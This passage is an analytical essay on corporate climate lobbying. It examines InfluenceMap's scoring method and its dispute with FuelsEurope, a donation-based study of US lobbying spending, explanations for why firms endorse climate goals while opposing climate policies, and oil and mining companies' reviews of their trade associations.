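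Engagement Intensity measures how actively an organization lobbies on climate, whatever its position. It adds up the evidence in the grid, giving more weight to important and recent items. A result above 12 indicates active lobbying, and one above 25 indicates a strategic campaign. The measure helps distinguish a company that has made a few hostile remarks from one that fights every bill, since both could have an Organization Score of 40.

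InfluenceMap gives no Organization Score to a company with an intensity below 5. It describes such companies both as having low levels of engagement and as insufficiently transparent, but the measure cannot distinguish between the two. A firm that endorses the Paris Agreement and then stays silent looks the same as one that lobbies only in private.

### The two benchmarks

InfluenceMap bases every score on a standard taken from governments and the IPCC, the UN's climate science body. It calls this method "policy neutral" because it does not decide for itself which policies are best.

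The government benchmark applies when a company comments on a specific proposal from a public body responsible for carrying out its country's climate plan. The country must also be a party to the Paris Agreement, and the proposal must not clearly conflict with IPCC findings. Researchers compare the company's position with the proposal as officials first intended it, before industry had much influence on the text. If a ministry proposed to cut truck emissions by 50% and lobbying reduced the figure to 30%, a company could not earn a high score by supporting the 30% target.

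In other cases, which now account for most of the evidence, researchers use the science benchmark. It covers general statements, such as claims about the future role of natural gas, and policies that a government has not yet drafted. InfluenceMap derives the benchmark from findings that hold across many of the IPCC's modelled scenarios, and prefers findings consistent with the deepest emissions cuts, which limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot.

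InfluenceMap also switches to the science benchmark when a government rejects the Paris Agreement. Its example is the EPA from November 2019, when the first Trump administration formally began to withdraw from the agreement. Without this rule, a company that opposed limits on methane would have gone from being rated obstructive to being rated supportive as soon as the EPA proposed to remove them. If the rule is applied consistently since the second US withdrawal, a company can't improve its score by supporting the EPA's repeal of its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

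However, the claim to neutrality is too strong. The IPCC describes its assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", meaning that it reports the likely effects of different measures and leaves the choice to governments. Turning those reports into a scale with a best and a worst answer takes judgement about which findings to use and how strictly to read them. The government benchmark also involves judgement, since it treats an official proposal as the right standard if it falls within the range that the IPCC's findings allow. A company that opposed a clumsy emission standard and wanted an equally demanding carbon tax would lose points on one question, though it could regain some on another.

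### The FuelsEurope dispute

FuelsEurope, the trade association for fuel manufacturers in the EU, named the items in its InfluenceMap assessment that it thought were wrong, which gives outsiders more to check than a general rejection would. In a letter published on 8 September 2023, FuelsEurope (2023) called the assessment "highly subjective, unfair, and disprovable" and suggested that InfluenceMap had chosen the ranking in advance. It also complained that, unlike in the past, it had not seen the assessment before publication.

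InfluenceMap (2024) replied the following July that it had consulted FuelsEurope before a 2021 report and had since kept the association's profile online, where anyone could comment on any item. The updated profile, based on 1,528 items, gave FuelsEurope an Organization Score of 48, a grade of D, and an Engagement Intensity of 54, more than twice the level that indicates a strategic campaign.

FuelsEurope was right about one item. InfluenceMap had scored a November 2022 joint statement on energy taxation at 0, saying it did not define "renewable and low-carbon fuels", but the definition was in a footnote on the first page. InfluenceMap raised the score to +1 and noted that this had not significantly changed the overall result.

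One correction could hardly have changed the score. If all 1,528 items counted equally and the conversion to a score out of 100 were linear, raising one item by one point would add less than 0.02 to the Organization Score. FuelsEurope would have needed about 120 such corrections to get from 48 to 50. InfluenceMap treats this volume of evidence as a protection against cherry-picking. It does protect against scattered mistakes, but not against a mistaken principle that researchers apply to hundreds of items, and the rest of the dispute was about principles.

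InfluenceMap scores each document on its own text. FuelsEurope argued that it had explained in many publications that by "renewable fuels" it meant non-fossil ones. But when the association's director wrote an open letter to the EU's auditors in February 2024 without explaining how producers would make such fuels, the letter scored 0. The practice is defensible because an official may read only that letter, but it disadvantages an organisation that has defined its terms elsewhere. It probably did FuelsEurope little harm. On a straight-line scale, a 0 is equivalent to 50, so only negative scores could have pulled the association below the threshold.

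The emissions-trading letter received one of those negative scores. Under the EU's emissions trading system, some industries get free permits to keep them from losing business to countries with no carbon price, a loss economists call carbon leakage. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, planned to phase out free permits as it introduced a charge on the carbon in imported goods. It argued that keeping both would give industry "double protection" and undermine the system's environmental aims.

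In a July 2022 letter, FuelsEurope and other signatories wrote that "higher climate ambition" should come with stronger protection against leakage. InfluenceMap scored this as unsupportive (−1). FuelsEurope objected that the letter had never challenged the level of ambition. InfluenceMap kept the score, saying that more specific opposition would have received −2.

FuelsEurope had a reasonable point about ambition in the narrow sense, because the total number of permits limits emissions, while free allocation mainly determines who pays. The signatories were also objecting to a European Parliament committee's plan to end free permits sooner. InfluenceMap's benchmark was the Commission's original plan, so a company could have opposed the committee's faster timetable and still accepted the benchmark. But the signatories also asked for "strengthened" protection, when the Commission wanted the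 free permits to end. That request justifies the −1 better than their complaint about the committee does.

The dispute over technology neutrality is harder to settle. Under this principle, a law should set a goal, such as lower emissions from cars, and let technologies compete to meet it. FuelsEurope wrote that InfluenceMap had "not made the case" that supporting the principle means less climate action. It said it saw electric vehicles as one of the main solutions and wanted renewable fuels, burned in ordinary and hybrid engines, to compete with them.

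InfluenceMap answered that it does not penalise the principle itself, but gives a negative score when an organisation uses it to weaken a policy that favours a particular technology. It cited the IPCC's findings that such policies had increased the use of renewable power and that electric vehicles running on low-emission electricity offer the largest potential for cutting emissions from land transport. It also noted that FuelsEurope had directly opposed an EU target to cut carbon dioxide emissions from heavy vehicles by 100%.

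The IPCC findings only partly support InfluenceMap. Electric vehicles can have the largest potential without being the only technology a law should allow, and the success of past subsidies for renewable power does not show that a neutral rule for trucks would fail. FuelsEurope's opposition to the 100% target is stronger evidence, because the association took an explicit position and lobbied against a particular policy that officials had proposed. A lobbying score cannot show whether a neutral law would have cut emissions as much, which is a question about transport policy.

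A grade of D is therefore good evidence that a group's lobbying is misaligned, but weaker evidence that the group is insincere. FuelsEurope endorses the Paris Agreement and the EU's goal of climate neutrality by 2050, and some of its negative scores come from what it presents as a disagreement over which policy instrument to use. But its members make liquid fuels, so they have a commercial reason to prefer instruments that keep combustion engines on the road.

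### What the scores leave out

InfluenceMap acknowledges that its evidence covers only the visible part of corporate lobbying, which leaves out undisclosed meetings and payments. Its methodology still listed government lobbying registers and paid advertising as proposed sources, and the Relationship Score excludes think tanks and public relations firms because too few of them disclose their clients. The scoring also does not directly count money spent. A news report of BP's $13 million contribution to the campaign against Washington State's carbon fee could enter the grid with a high importance rating, but so could a strongly worded letter that cost almost nothing.

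Coverage is also uneven across countries. InfluenceMap says its work is deepest in North America, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Australia, and it is still strengthening its analysis of Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Mexico. A small difference between the scores of a German company and an Indian one may reflect how much each government publishes.

InfluenceMap's scores do not measure influence. An association with a score of 45 may have rewritten a law with a single amendment, while one with a score of 20 may have lost every vote it fought. Engagement Intensity does not measure influence either, because it records activity rather than results. InfluenceMap lists the effect of a particular company on a particular decision as a subject for further research.

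InfluenceMap's treatment of public disagreement is more questionable. If a company publicly disagrees with its association on climate policy, InfluenceMap reduces that association's weight in the company's Relationship Score. Suppose a company has a tie of strength 8 to an association with a score of 30 and a power rating of 9, and a tie of strength 4 to another with a score of 80 and a power rating of 4. If, for this example only, each association's weight is its tie strength multiplied by its power rating, the Relationship Score is 39. A public statement of disagreement that halved the strength of the first tie would raise the score to 45, even though the company would still pay the same dues and the association would lobby as before.

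A member that dissents in public arguably deserves some credit, because it weakens the association's claim to speak for its whole industry. But posting a statement on a company website takes little effort, and few legislators may see it. A better rule would give credit for dissent that the company repeats to the officials the association is lobbying.

### Measuring lobbying by money

Researchers can use federal lobbying reports to measure some of the spending that InfluenceMap leaves out. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2024), a working paper revised in May 2026, analyses US reports from 2001 to 2025. Companies listed on US stock exchanges filed 288,596 of them. About 10% mentioned a climate bill or a climate term such as "greenhouse gas" or "fuel economy".

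A report gives the total a company spent but does not divide it by issue, so the researchers assumed that every issue cost the same:

climate lobbying = total spending × (climate issues ÷ all issues)

A $300,000 report that listed three issues, one of them about climate, would count as $100,000 of climate lobbying.

Because the reports do not show which side a company took, Leippold and colleagues inferred it from political donations. They classed a company's climate lobbying as "anti-climate" if its executives had given at least 75% of their donations over the previous three years to Republicans, and as "pro-climate" if at least 75% had gone to Democrats. If they could not classify the lobbying from executives' donations, they used the donations of the lobbyists named in the report. They could assign a side to about 59% of all the reports.

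This works only if party is a good guide to climate policy and each company's executives mostly support one party. To check the link between party and policy, the researchers used scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that rates members of Congress from 0 to 1 by their votes. Democrats averaged above 0.8 throughout the period, while nearly all the Republican scores were below 0.2. The researchers also found that 83% of executive teams gave more than three-quarters of their donations to one party. ExxonMobil's executives have given 97% to Republicans since 2010, and General Motors' executives have given 78% to Democrats.

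The researchers checked their labels in three ways. First, they had GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, read the descriptions of climate issues in the lobbying reports. It found no clear position in 76% of the reports, but its reading of the rest tended to match the donations. They also compared the labels with what companies had told CDP about their lobbying, and with InfluenceMap's grades. Companies that spent more on "anti-climate" lobbying, relative to their assets, were more likely to have a grade between D and F, and those that spent more on "pro-climate" lobbying were more likely to have one between A and C.

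The match with the grades gives some support to both methods, because donations and policy statements are separate kinds of evidence. The test is limited because the researchers could match only 274 US-listed companies to an InfluenceMap grade, out of more than 4,000 that had filed lobbying reports. They estimated that errors in assigning sides account for about 3% of the variation in their "anti-climate" measure and 24% in their "pro-climate" one. This estimate also relied partly on InfluenceMap's grades, so it could miss errors the two methods share.

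Companies that lobbied on climate in a given year spent an average of $267,000 that year on "anti-climate" lobbying and $195,000 on "pro-climate" lobbying. These averages cover 3,087 such cases and include zeros for companies that spent nothing on one side. The medians are far lower, at $25,000 and zero respectively, so a small number of large spenders account for most of the total. Oil and gas companies spent about $262 million on "anti-climate" lobbying over the 25 years, and utilities spent $251 million. Utilities also spent the most on "pro-climate" lobbying. Those that relied on coal and gas tended to oppose climate policy, and those that relied on nuclear power tended to support it, in line with their commercial interests.

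InfluenceMap estimated that five oil majors spent $200 million on climate lobbying in a single year, far more than Leippold and colleagues' total for the oil industry. InfluenceMap defined lobbying much more broadly, while Leippold and colleagues' main figures cover only what companies reported under the federal disclosure law.

Leippold and colleagues also found that from 2010 on, companies that did more "anti-climate" lobbying had higher stock returns. An increase of one standard deviation in this lobbying was associated with returns about 3% a year higher. They found no such link before 2010, and none for "pro-climate" lobbying in either period.

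The researchers attribute the higher returns to risk, not to investors rewarding obstruction. They argue that companies lobby hardest against climate policy when they have most to lose from it, so investors who recognise the risk pay less for the shares and earn a higher return on average later. Two other results fit this explanation. Share prices dipped in the days after companies disclosed "anti-climate" lobbying. Such companies' shares also outperformed others in April 2010, when a key Republican senator abandoned the Waxman-Markey emissions trading bill, and underperformed in July 2022, when Senate Democrats unexpectedly agreed on the Inflation Reduction Act.

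The 3% figure is less certain than it looks. When the researchers compared the heaviest "anti-climate" lobbyists with companies that did no climate lobbying, the difference in returns was too small to distinguish from chance. It became statistically significant only after they adjusted for other known influences on share prices. Companies also choose whether to lobby, so some other trait may explain both their lobbying and their returns.

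The measure's main weakness is that it uses party as a stand-in for policy. An executive may give to Republicans because of taxes, while the company still wants a carbon price. Leippold and colleagues found that Republican-leaning companies' lobbying on other subjects did not predict returns. This suggests that the study's financial result reflects more than party loyalty, but it does not show that any particular company was labelled correctly.

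The method also works poorly for companies that take different sides on different policies. When a company is classified by its executives' donations, all of its climate lobbying that year gets the same label. If an oil company with Republican executives lobbied in 2022 for the new hydrogen tax credit and against the methane fee, both efforts would count as "anti-climate". The data omit state campaigns such as the one in Washington, and the researchers' separate estimate for trade associations assumes that memberships did not change between 2001 and June 2024. The data are better suited to comparing industries than to accusing a company of a say-do gap, which requires evidence of what that company asked for.

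## Why firms endorse a goal and oppose the policies for it

A low lobbying score shows that a firm's requests to government fall short of its public commitments, but not why. The firm may be deceiving people, or its sustainability staff may never have read what its lobbyists send out. The reason matters to anyone who wants the firm to change, because publicity that would embarrass a careless firm may have no effect if the deception is deliberate. Political scientists and management researchers offer five main explanations. Several could apply to a large company at once, but they differ on who lobbies, through whom, and what happens when outsiders notice the gap.

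### Two messages for two audiences

The bluntest explanation is that the firm deliberately tells customers and investors that it cares about the climate, tells legislators something else, and counts on neither group learning what the other was told. Accounting researchers describe this with a metaphor from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1959 compared social life to a theatre. People perform "frontstage" for an audience and drop the act "backstage", out of its sight.

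*The Frontstage and Backstage of Corporate Sustainability Reporting* (Cho, Laine and colleagues, 2018) applied the metaphor to seven large American oil and gas companies. Its test case was a 2006 bill to allow drilling on the coastal plain of the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska. The House passed the bill 225 to 201, but it never became law.

To study the frontstage, the researchers coded 21 sustainability reports that the companies published between 2004 and 2006. All seven companies professed a commitment to the environment, and ExxonMobil called protecting biodiversity "a fundamental part of our environmental management system". None of the reports referred directly to the refuge. Three companies mentioned their political activities, but too vaguely for a reader to learn what they had lobbied for.

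The study's evidence of what the companies did backstage comes from their political action committees (PACs), which collect donations from people associated with a company and give them to candidates. The seven PACs gave about $3.8 million over the 2004 and 2006 election cycles, 85.5% of it to Republicans. On the House committee that handled the bill, the 36 members who voted for drilling received an average of $21,194, and the 23 who voted against it received an average of $1,222.

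Most of that difference could reflect party, since 21 of the 23 opponents were Democrats. But committee members also received more than other representatives after the researchers adjusted for party and environmental voting record, which suggests the companies aimed their money at the people handling the bill. The evidence that the money changed votes is much weaker. It met only a lenient statistical standard, and companies may give to legislators who already agree with them. The voting record used in the adjustment also seems to include the vote on this bill, which makes the result harder to interpret.

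The study supports the idea of two channels, but it concerns drilling rather than climate policy. A company could also believe, however doubtful that is, that it can drill in a refuge without harming wildlife. In that case, its reports and donations would not conflict.

A firm that deliberately sends two messages can be expected to make its most hostile requests where the fewest people will see them, such as in private meetings or an association's letters. If someone exposes the gap, the firm would probably apologise, reword its statements and move the lobbying somewhere less visible. But concealment alone does not show that a firm is hiding hostile lobbying. Leippold and colleagues, whose study of federal lobbying reports measured spending on each side, also describe "camouflaged lobbying", in which firms leave climate keywords out of their reports. This was particularly common among firms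 that were new to climate lobbying and firms that had moved from opposing climate policy to supporting it.

### The member with the most to lose

A gap between firms' words and their lobbying can also appear without any firm intending it, if a trade association settles on what its most threatened members will accept. Suppose a climate bill would earn nine members of an association $1 million each and cost the tenth $50 million. The tenth would spend up to $50 million to stop the association from endorsing the bill, while the other nine together would spend no more than $9 million to secure the endorsement. The tenth can also threaten to leave, after which the association could no longer claim to speak for the whole sector. The other nine might therefore sincerely support climate policy while paying dues to an association that doesn't support it.

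However, this reasoning explains an association's silence better than its opposition. When members disagree, the easiest compromise is a vague statement or none at all. An association will campaign against a bill only if the members it threatens pay for the campaign themselves, or if the other members agree with them more than they admit in public.

There is good evidence that opposition to climate action extends well beyond the obvious polluters. Cory, Lerner and Osgood (2020), in *Supply Chain Linkages and the Extended Carbon Coalition*, compiled data on more than 80 public coalitions active in US climate politics, with over 13,000 members in total. Twenty-seven of the coalitions opposed climate action. Most of the opponents did not operate in the industries that emit the most carbon or use the most electricity.

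The researchers attribute this to supply chains. A carbon price raises an aluminium smelter's electricity bill, which can also hurt the mine that sells it bauxite and the manufacturer that buys its metal. Firms that bought more from heavily emitting industries, or sold more to them, were more likely to join a coalition against climate action. In the full article, Cory, Lerner and Osgood (2021) report that groups which had publicly opposed cutting emissions did 66% of all US lobbying on climate policy. That figure includes all of these groups' climate lobbying, whatever they asked for each time.

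Many members besides the oil and coal companies also stand to lose something, so these results are evidence against the idea that a few oil and coal companies lead an indifferent majority. But the data cover membership of coalitions, not the arguments inside them, so they cannot show how any particular association reached its position.

If the most threatened members set a trade association's position, other members' own letters to government should be milder than the association's. Public exposure of the association's lobbying should make these other members distance themselves from it, but the association should keep lobbying as before. Its position should change only when the threatened members leave or change their business.

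### Firms that gain from some rules and lose from others

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as fossil fuel plants, and owners of assets that it threatens, such as coastal property. Many companies do not fall neatly on either side. An oil company that also sells natural gas could gain from a moderate carbon tax, because coal emits more than twice as much carbon as gas and power stations would switch to gas. The same company would lose from a strict limit on methane leaks, so it could support the tax and fight the limit to serve its profits.

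Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), works out when a costly rule is good for a firm. In her model, two firms first offer campaign contributions to a policymaker, who chooses how strict regulation will be. The firms then compete by deciding how much to produce. Written in terms of costs, a firm's profit is:

profit = (demand + rival's added cost − 2 × own added cost)² ÷ 9

"Demand" is the size of the market, and "added cost" is how much the rule raises the cost of making one unit. The firm therefore gains only if the rule raises its rival's costs by more than twice as much as its own. In a made-up example where demand is 10, each firm earns about 11.1 without regulation. If a rule adds 0.25 to the cleaner firm's costs and 1 to its rival's, the cleaner firm's profit rises to about 12.3 and the rival's falls to about 7.6. If the rule still adds 0.25 to the cleaner firm's costs but only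 0.4 to its rival's, the cleaner firm's profit falls to about 10.9, so it no longer has a reason to lobby for the rule even though its costs are lower than its rival's.

Kennard tested the idea on the 2009 Waxman-Markey bill, a plan for national emissions trading. She counted a company as a supporter if it both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Her sample had 8,216 listed US companies in 276 industries, but missing data reduced her two main tests to 2,722 and 531 companies. To estimate how much the bill would cost each company's competitors, she used the share of them located in areas that had coal reserves or relied heavily on coal power.

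A company whose competitors faced high costs (one standard deviation above the mean) was about 70% more likely than the base rate to lobby for the bill. The carbon intensity of its own area made little difference. Kennard cautions that these are correlations. Location is also a rough guide to costs, since a company's headquarters and factories can be in different places.

Aluminium companies split over the bill in the way she describes. Alcoa, which ran nearly 70% of its smelting on hydroelectric power, was among the bill's most vocal supporters. Its rival Noranda, whose only smelter bought electricity from a coal-burning utility, lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico. Xcel Energy, a Colorado utility, opposed the state's 2004 renewable energy standard but campaigned for a stricter one in 2007, after discovering that the standard hurt its competitors' older gas plants more.

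Kennard's measure records only supportive lobbying, so it cannot identify firms that back one climate policy and fight another. But her results support the premise behind hedging, that firms judge a rule by its effect on them and their rivals rather than on the climate. Genovese (2019) argues that a sector's pollution is more likely to shape its view of international climate agreements when the sector is heavily exposed to trade, because firms with foreign competitors may be less able to absorb the cost.

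A treaty can also protect a firm from stricter rules at home. *Market responses to global governance* makes this argument about European companies that received free carbon permits between 2005 and 2008. These companies can profit from an international agreement if it helps to keep domestic rules lenient. Such a company would have good reason both to praise the treaty and to lobby against stricter domestic rules.

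Firms also endorse climate goals as a hedge against regulation they expect. Duke Energy, a utility that generated nearly 70% of its electricity from coal, joined BP and others in the US Climate Action Partnership, whose draft legislation became the model for Waxman-Markey. By then, federal regulation looked likely with or without a new law, and the large emitters in the group wanted free permits in return for their support. Jim Rogers, then Duke's chief executive, had said that such issues were like a parade in Washington, and that a company could either let itself be walked over or jump to the front and pretend to lead.

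Political scientists call such support strategic, meaning the firm accepts a policy it dislikes because it expects a worse one otherwise. The support ends when the firm no longer expects the worse policy. American Electric Power, another utility that relied mainly on coal, backed emissions trading in the late 2000s but opposed the Obama administration's limits on power plant emissions a few years later. General Motors sided with the Trump administration in 2019 when it loosened fuel economy standards, and changed sides again soon after Trump lost the 2020 election.

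If hedging explains the gap, exposing the gap should achieve little by itself. The firm can defend each position separately, and will change one when its costs or the political odds change.

### Separate departments and conflicting demands

Management researchers use "decoupling" to mean a separation between an organisation's stated commitments and its daily work, as when sustainability staff and lobbyists work separately. The contradiction can arise without anyone planning it, and senior managers may not know about it.

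The endorsement may also originate outside the firm's lobbying team. Lerner and Osgood mapped the board memberships of American public companies and found that new climate practices spread among companies that shared directors or whose directors met on other boards. A director could pick up a commitment elsewhere, and the company could easily publish it before asking its lobbyists whether they can support it.

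A less innocent explanation is "organized hypocrisy", which the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson defined as "a way of handling conflicts by reflecting them in inconsistencies among talk, decisions ..." (quoted in Cho, 2019, *Sustainability Reporting*). Shareholders may want more oil production while environmental groups want less. No single policy will satisfy both, so the company says what one group wants to hear and does what the other wants. Cho, Laine and colleagues (2015), in *Organized hypocrisy, organizational façades, and sustainability reporting*, argue that these conflicting demands and the economic system in which companies operate constrain what any one company can do.

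The 2015 and 2018 papers came from one project by the same four researchers, and both concern oil companies during the Alaska drilling debate. The 2015 paper explains the companies' behaviour mainly as a response to conflicting pressures, while the 2018 paper explains it as concealment. The public record is not enough to show which is right, because a sustainability office and a Washington office that never spoke to each other could have produced the same reports and donations as a single executive who directed both. An investigator would have to know who approved each document and what that person had already seen.

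Exposure should also have different effects under the two versions. A company that hadn't noticed the contradiction can correct it quickly, because someone with authority over both offices only has to compare their work. A company that uses talk to relieve pressure will probably respond with more talk, such as a new policy or a longer report, and leave its lobbying alone. Cho thinks organized hypocrisy severely limits the chance that sustainability reports will ever become substantive.

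### Honest disagreement about the instrument

A firm may oppose a climate policy because it sincerely prefers a different kind of policy, or because it thinks one country should not act alone. Kennard cites estimates that European primary aluminium production fell by as much as 40% after the EU introduced carbon trading, despite measures to prevent this. The estimates come from Eurometaux, the European metals industry's association, so they deserve some suspicion. But if smelting moves to countries with dirtier electricity, a rule that cuts European emissions could raise global emissions. A smelting company could therefore want a strong global treaty but oppose a strict national rule, for the sake of the climate as well as its profits.

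A firm with such a view can be expected to lobby for it openly, under its own name, and to support a bill that contains its preferred policy instrument even when the bill is strict. It should have little reason to avoid publicity, since it tells legislators and the public the same thing.

This explanation fits poorly with Kennard's findings. A company's opinion about the best climate policy should not depend on whether its competitors are near coal reserves, yet the competitors' locations helped to predict which companies backed Waxman-Markey. Xcel changed its mind after finding that the rule was profitable, which doesn't look like a change of economic theory. This evidence doesn't prove insincerity, because managers can come to believe whatever suits their company. But it suggests that a firm's arguments about policy instruments deserve more weight when they go against its interests.

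### From explanation to remedy

Exposing the gap between a company's promises and its lobbying works best when the board is unaware of it. If the company's departments have drifted apart, a published comparison gives the board new information and a reason to act. Sullivan and colleagues recommend that companies publish such a comparison every year, covering their own lobbying and that of their agents and associations, and explain any mismatch. Investors who helped to develop the Global Standard supported their work, so it is unsurprising that they recommend a remedy investors can ask for. It is still a sensible first step, because it costs little and because ignorance can no longer explain the gap if the lobbying is unchanged a year after the board has seen the comparison.

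A firm that deliberately sends two messages already knows that its public statements and its lobbying conflict. Publicity can hurt such a firm only if someone then penalizes it, for example by voting against its directors or taking business elsewhere. Without a penalty, the firm's easiest response is to hide its lobbying better. Compulsory disclosure would help more than a voluntary report, which lets the firm choose what to leave out.

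Pressing individual members may not change an association's position if the members with the most at stake set it. A joint threat by several members to leave would put more pressure on the association, since it would lose both money and its claim to represent the sector if they left.

For firms that hedge, the effective remedy is to change what they stand to gain or lose. Governments often try this by compensating the firms that a policy would hurt. Cory and colleagues advise that compensation may have to reach far more firms than people usually assume, because the costs spread through supply chains. In Kennard's model, however, helping a dirtier firm adapt narrows the cleaner firm's advantage, as in the example where the rival's added cost fell from 1 to 0.4. The cleaner firm may then stop lobbying for the policy, and in some cases the policymaker chooses weaker regulation than before. Compensation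 is therefore safest where it wins over more opponents than it loses supporters, which a government would have to estimate industry by industry.

When a firm honestly objects to the policy chosen to reach a goal, the useful response is to ask it for a written alternative, including how much that would cut emissions, and then see whether the firm lobbies for it. Shaming the firm into silence could make policy worse, because its objection may be right.

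### Tests for any industry

Internal emails would settle many cases, as subpoenaed documents did for some of the oil companies' decisions, but outsiders rarely get them. The tests below rely mostly on public records and work better when the observer writes down the expected result before checking them.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Two messages for two audiences | The firm's least visible lobbying is its most hostile, and moves to another channel after exposure | The firm asks officials for what it promises the public |
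| The member with the most to lose | Other members' own lobbying is milder than the association's | Those members ask for the same things under their own names |
| Gains from some rules, losses from others | The firm's position follows its costs relative to its rivals', or changes with the party in power | The firm keeps supporting a rule that helps its rivals |
| Separate departments | Different offices approved the promise and the lobbying, and the gap closes soon after the board learns of it | The same executives approved both |
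| Honest disagreement about the instrument | The firm named its preferred instrument early and supports strict bills that use it | The firm opposes its own preferred instrument when a workable bill appears |

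## Company reviews of trade associations and the exits that followed

An association review is a company's published audit of its trade associations' climate positions, along with what it plans to do about conflicts. For years companies could disown an association's lobbying without publishing where they disagreed with it, and the reviews are meant to end that. The mining company BHP published an influential early review in December 2017, and about 40 large companies had followed by January 2022, mostly under pressure from shareholders.

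Companies had left associations over climate policy long before that. The Global Climate Coalition, a US business group founded in 1989, fought the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for rich countries. BP left the coalition in 1997, Shell in 1998 and Ford in 1999, and several other large members followed in 2000. The coalition closed soon after President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001. But BP and Shell remained members and funders of the American Petroleum Institute (API), which had also opposed Kyoto.

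### How a review works

In a review, a company lists its memberships, compares the associations' positions with its own, grades the conflicts, and then decides whether to stay, press for change or leave. BHP's *Industry association review* (2017) began with the 21 associations BHP belonged to that took an active position on climate and energy. It compared their positions with BHP's on ten policies, each of which appeared in BHP's published climate position, was central to its climate strategy, or was one on which BHP itself lobbied heavily. The accounting firm EY collected each association's public statements and noted where they differed from BHP's view.

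BHP then judged which differences were "material", based on how clear and consistent the association's position was and whether it was reasonable to claim a conflict. BHP did not count silence as a difference, so an association that said nothing about carbon pricing could not be in conflict with BHP over it. BHP also used only public evidence, which left out anything an association had told officials in private.

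If a difference between its position and an association's was likely to have a significant effect on the policy debate, BHP considered whether the association's other benefits justified membership. If they did not, BHP would leave. If they did, it would stay, ask the association to stop lobbying on the issue, and reconsider its membership if the lobbying had not stopped within 12 months. BHP would not make this request if there was broad industry consensus behind the association's position, although that is when a dissenting member has the least chance of changing the position by argument.

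### BHP and the World Coal Association

BHP found seven material differences with its trade associations. Four were with the US Chamber of Commerce, which opposed a carbon price, called the 2°C goal unachievable and argued that the Paris Agreement was ineffective. Two were with the Minerals Council of Australia, and one was with the World Coal Association. The World Coal Association claimed to be neutral between technologies but had backed the Australian government's decision to abandon a clean energy target because it thought the decision would help investment in newer coal plants.

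BHP (2018) announced the following April that it would leave the coal association and stay in the Chamber, although its differences with the Chamber remained. BHP valued the Chamber's work on free trade and had been invited to join its energy and environment committee, while the coal association offered little except information. BHP had four conflicts with the Chamber and only one with the coal association, but it gave more weight to the benefits of membership than to the number of conflicts.

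The World Coal Association accused BHP of "posturing" and of misrepresenting its policies (Ker 2017, *BHP misrepresented climate stance, says lobby group the World Coal Association*). It is fair to complain that BHP published its findings without first showing them to any association, but BHP gave the coal association more than three months to respond before making a final decision.

BHP had paid the Minerals Council A$1.86 million in 2016, about 17% of the council's subscription income, and gave it up to a year to stop lobbying on the two disputed issues. Within three months the council changed its position and published a new energy and climate policy that addressed both. This is the best evidence from these reviews that a member can change an association by putting its membership in doubt, but it shows only a change in written policy. BHP said it would still have to work with the council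 to get the new policy reflected in the council's public advocacy.

### Shell, BP and the refiners

Shell's *Industry Associations Climate Review* (2019) covered 19 of the hundreds of associations that Shell companies belonged to. Shell chose groups that investors and campaigners had already noticed, in places where it had large businesses. It compared them on the Paris goal, carbon pricing, support for low-carbon technologies and the role of natural gas. It found nine aligned, nine with "some misalignment" and one, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), with "material misalignment". AFPM, which represents US refiners, opposed carbon pricing, supported the Trump administration's plan to loosen fuel economy standards, and had not endorsed the Paris goal. Shell decided not to renew its AFPM membership for 2020.

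The nine associations that Shell stayed in despite some misalignment included API, the US Chamber and the Western States Petroleum Association (WSPA). WSPA had run the campaign against Washington State's carbon fee the year before. Shell reasoned that it and WSPA both supported carbon pricing and had only taken different approaches to one proposal. Shell wrote that it had decided against dedicating funds to the campaign, but it did not mention in its account of the vote that money it had paid to WSPA had gone to the campaign.

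Adam Matthews of the Church of England Pensions Board, who had led talks with Shell as an investor, called the review "an industry first" (Gulf Times, *Shell to quit US refining lobby*). Mulvey (2019), in *Shell Puts Trade Groups on Notice about Climate Policy*, agreed that it set a higher standard of transparency but could not see why Shell was staying in other groups that spread climate disinformation.

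BP's *Our participation in trade associations* (2020) compared 30 associations with seven of the company's positions. It graded 22 as aligned, five as partially aligned and three as not aligned. BP left the three that were not aligned. Two of them, AFPM and WSPA, disagreed with BP about carbon pricing. The third, the Western Energy Alliance, opposed federal regulation of methane. BP was also selling its assets in the states where the alliance worked, so it had less use for that membership. BP stayed in the five partially aligned associations: API, the US Chamber, the National Association of Manufacturers and two petroleum associations in Canada and Australia.

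Congressional investigators later obtained a draft paper for BP's board, *Trade association review and report*, that explained why the company was doing this. The paper said that InfluenceMap's 2019 report on oil lobbying had a "questionable methodology", but that the story it had created was harming the industry's reputation. It noted that BHP, Shell and Total had already published reviews. At that stage BP planned to leave two associations rather than three. The paper also suggested publishing BP's total spending on memberships and lobbying, which BP believed no company had yet done. Concern for its reputation gave BP a reason to concentrate on associations that outsiders were already criticising, though this does not make its findings wrong.

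### Total and the American Petroleum Institute

On 15 January 2021 Total, now TotalEnergies, became the first major oil company to leave API. Total said it assessed its main associations every year against six points, including climate science, the Paris Agreement, carbon pricing and support for renewable energy. It found API only "partially aligned", the grade BP had given API a year earlier.

Dunn (2021), in *French energy giant Total to exit influential U.S. industry group*, reported that Total objected to the American Petroleum Institute (API)'s support for rolling back methane rules. Total also complained about carbon pricing and API's campaigning against government funding for electric cars. According to S&P Global (2021), Total also said that API had supported election candidates who argued against US participation in the Paris Agreement. Rappler's *Total quits American Petroleum Institute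 over climate policies* reported that API thanked Total for its membership and replied that it did not support energy subsidies.

All four companies had assessed API, and they reached different verdicts.

| Company and year | Basis of comparison | Verdict on API | Associations it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| BHP, 2017 | Ten policies important to BHP | No material difference | World Coal Association |
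| Shell, 2019 | Four subjects | Some misalignment | AFPM |
| BP, 2020 | Seven broad positions | Partially aligned | AFPM, WSPA, Western Energy Alliance |
| Total, 2021 | Six points | Partially aligned | API |

### How the criterion decides the result

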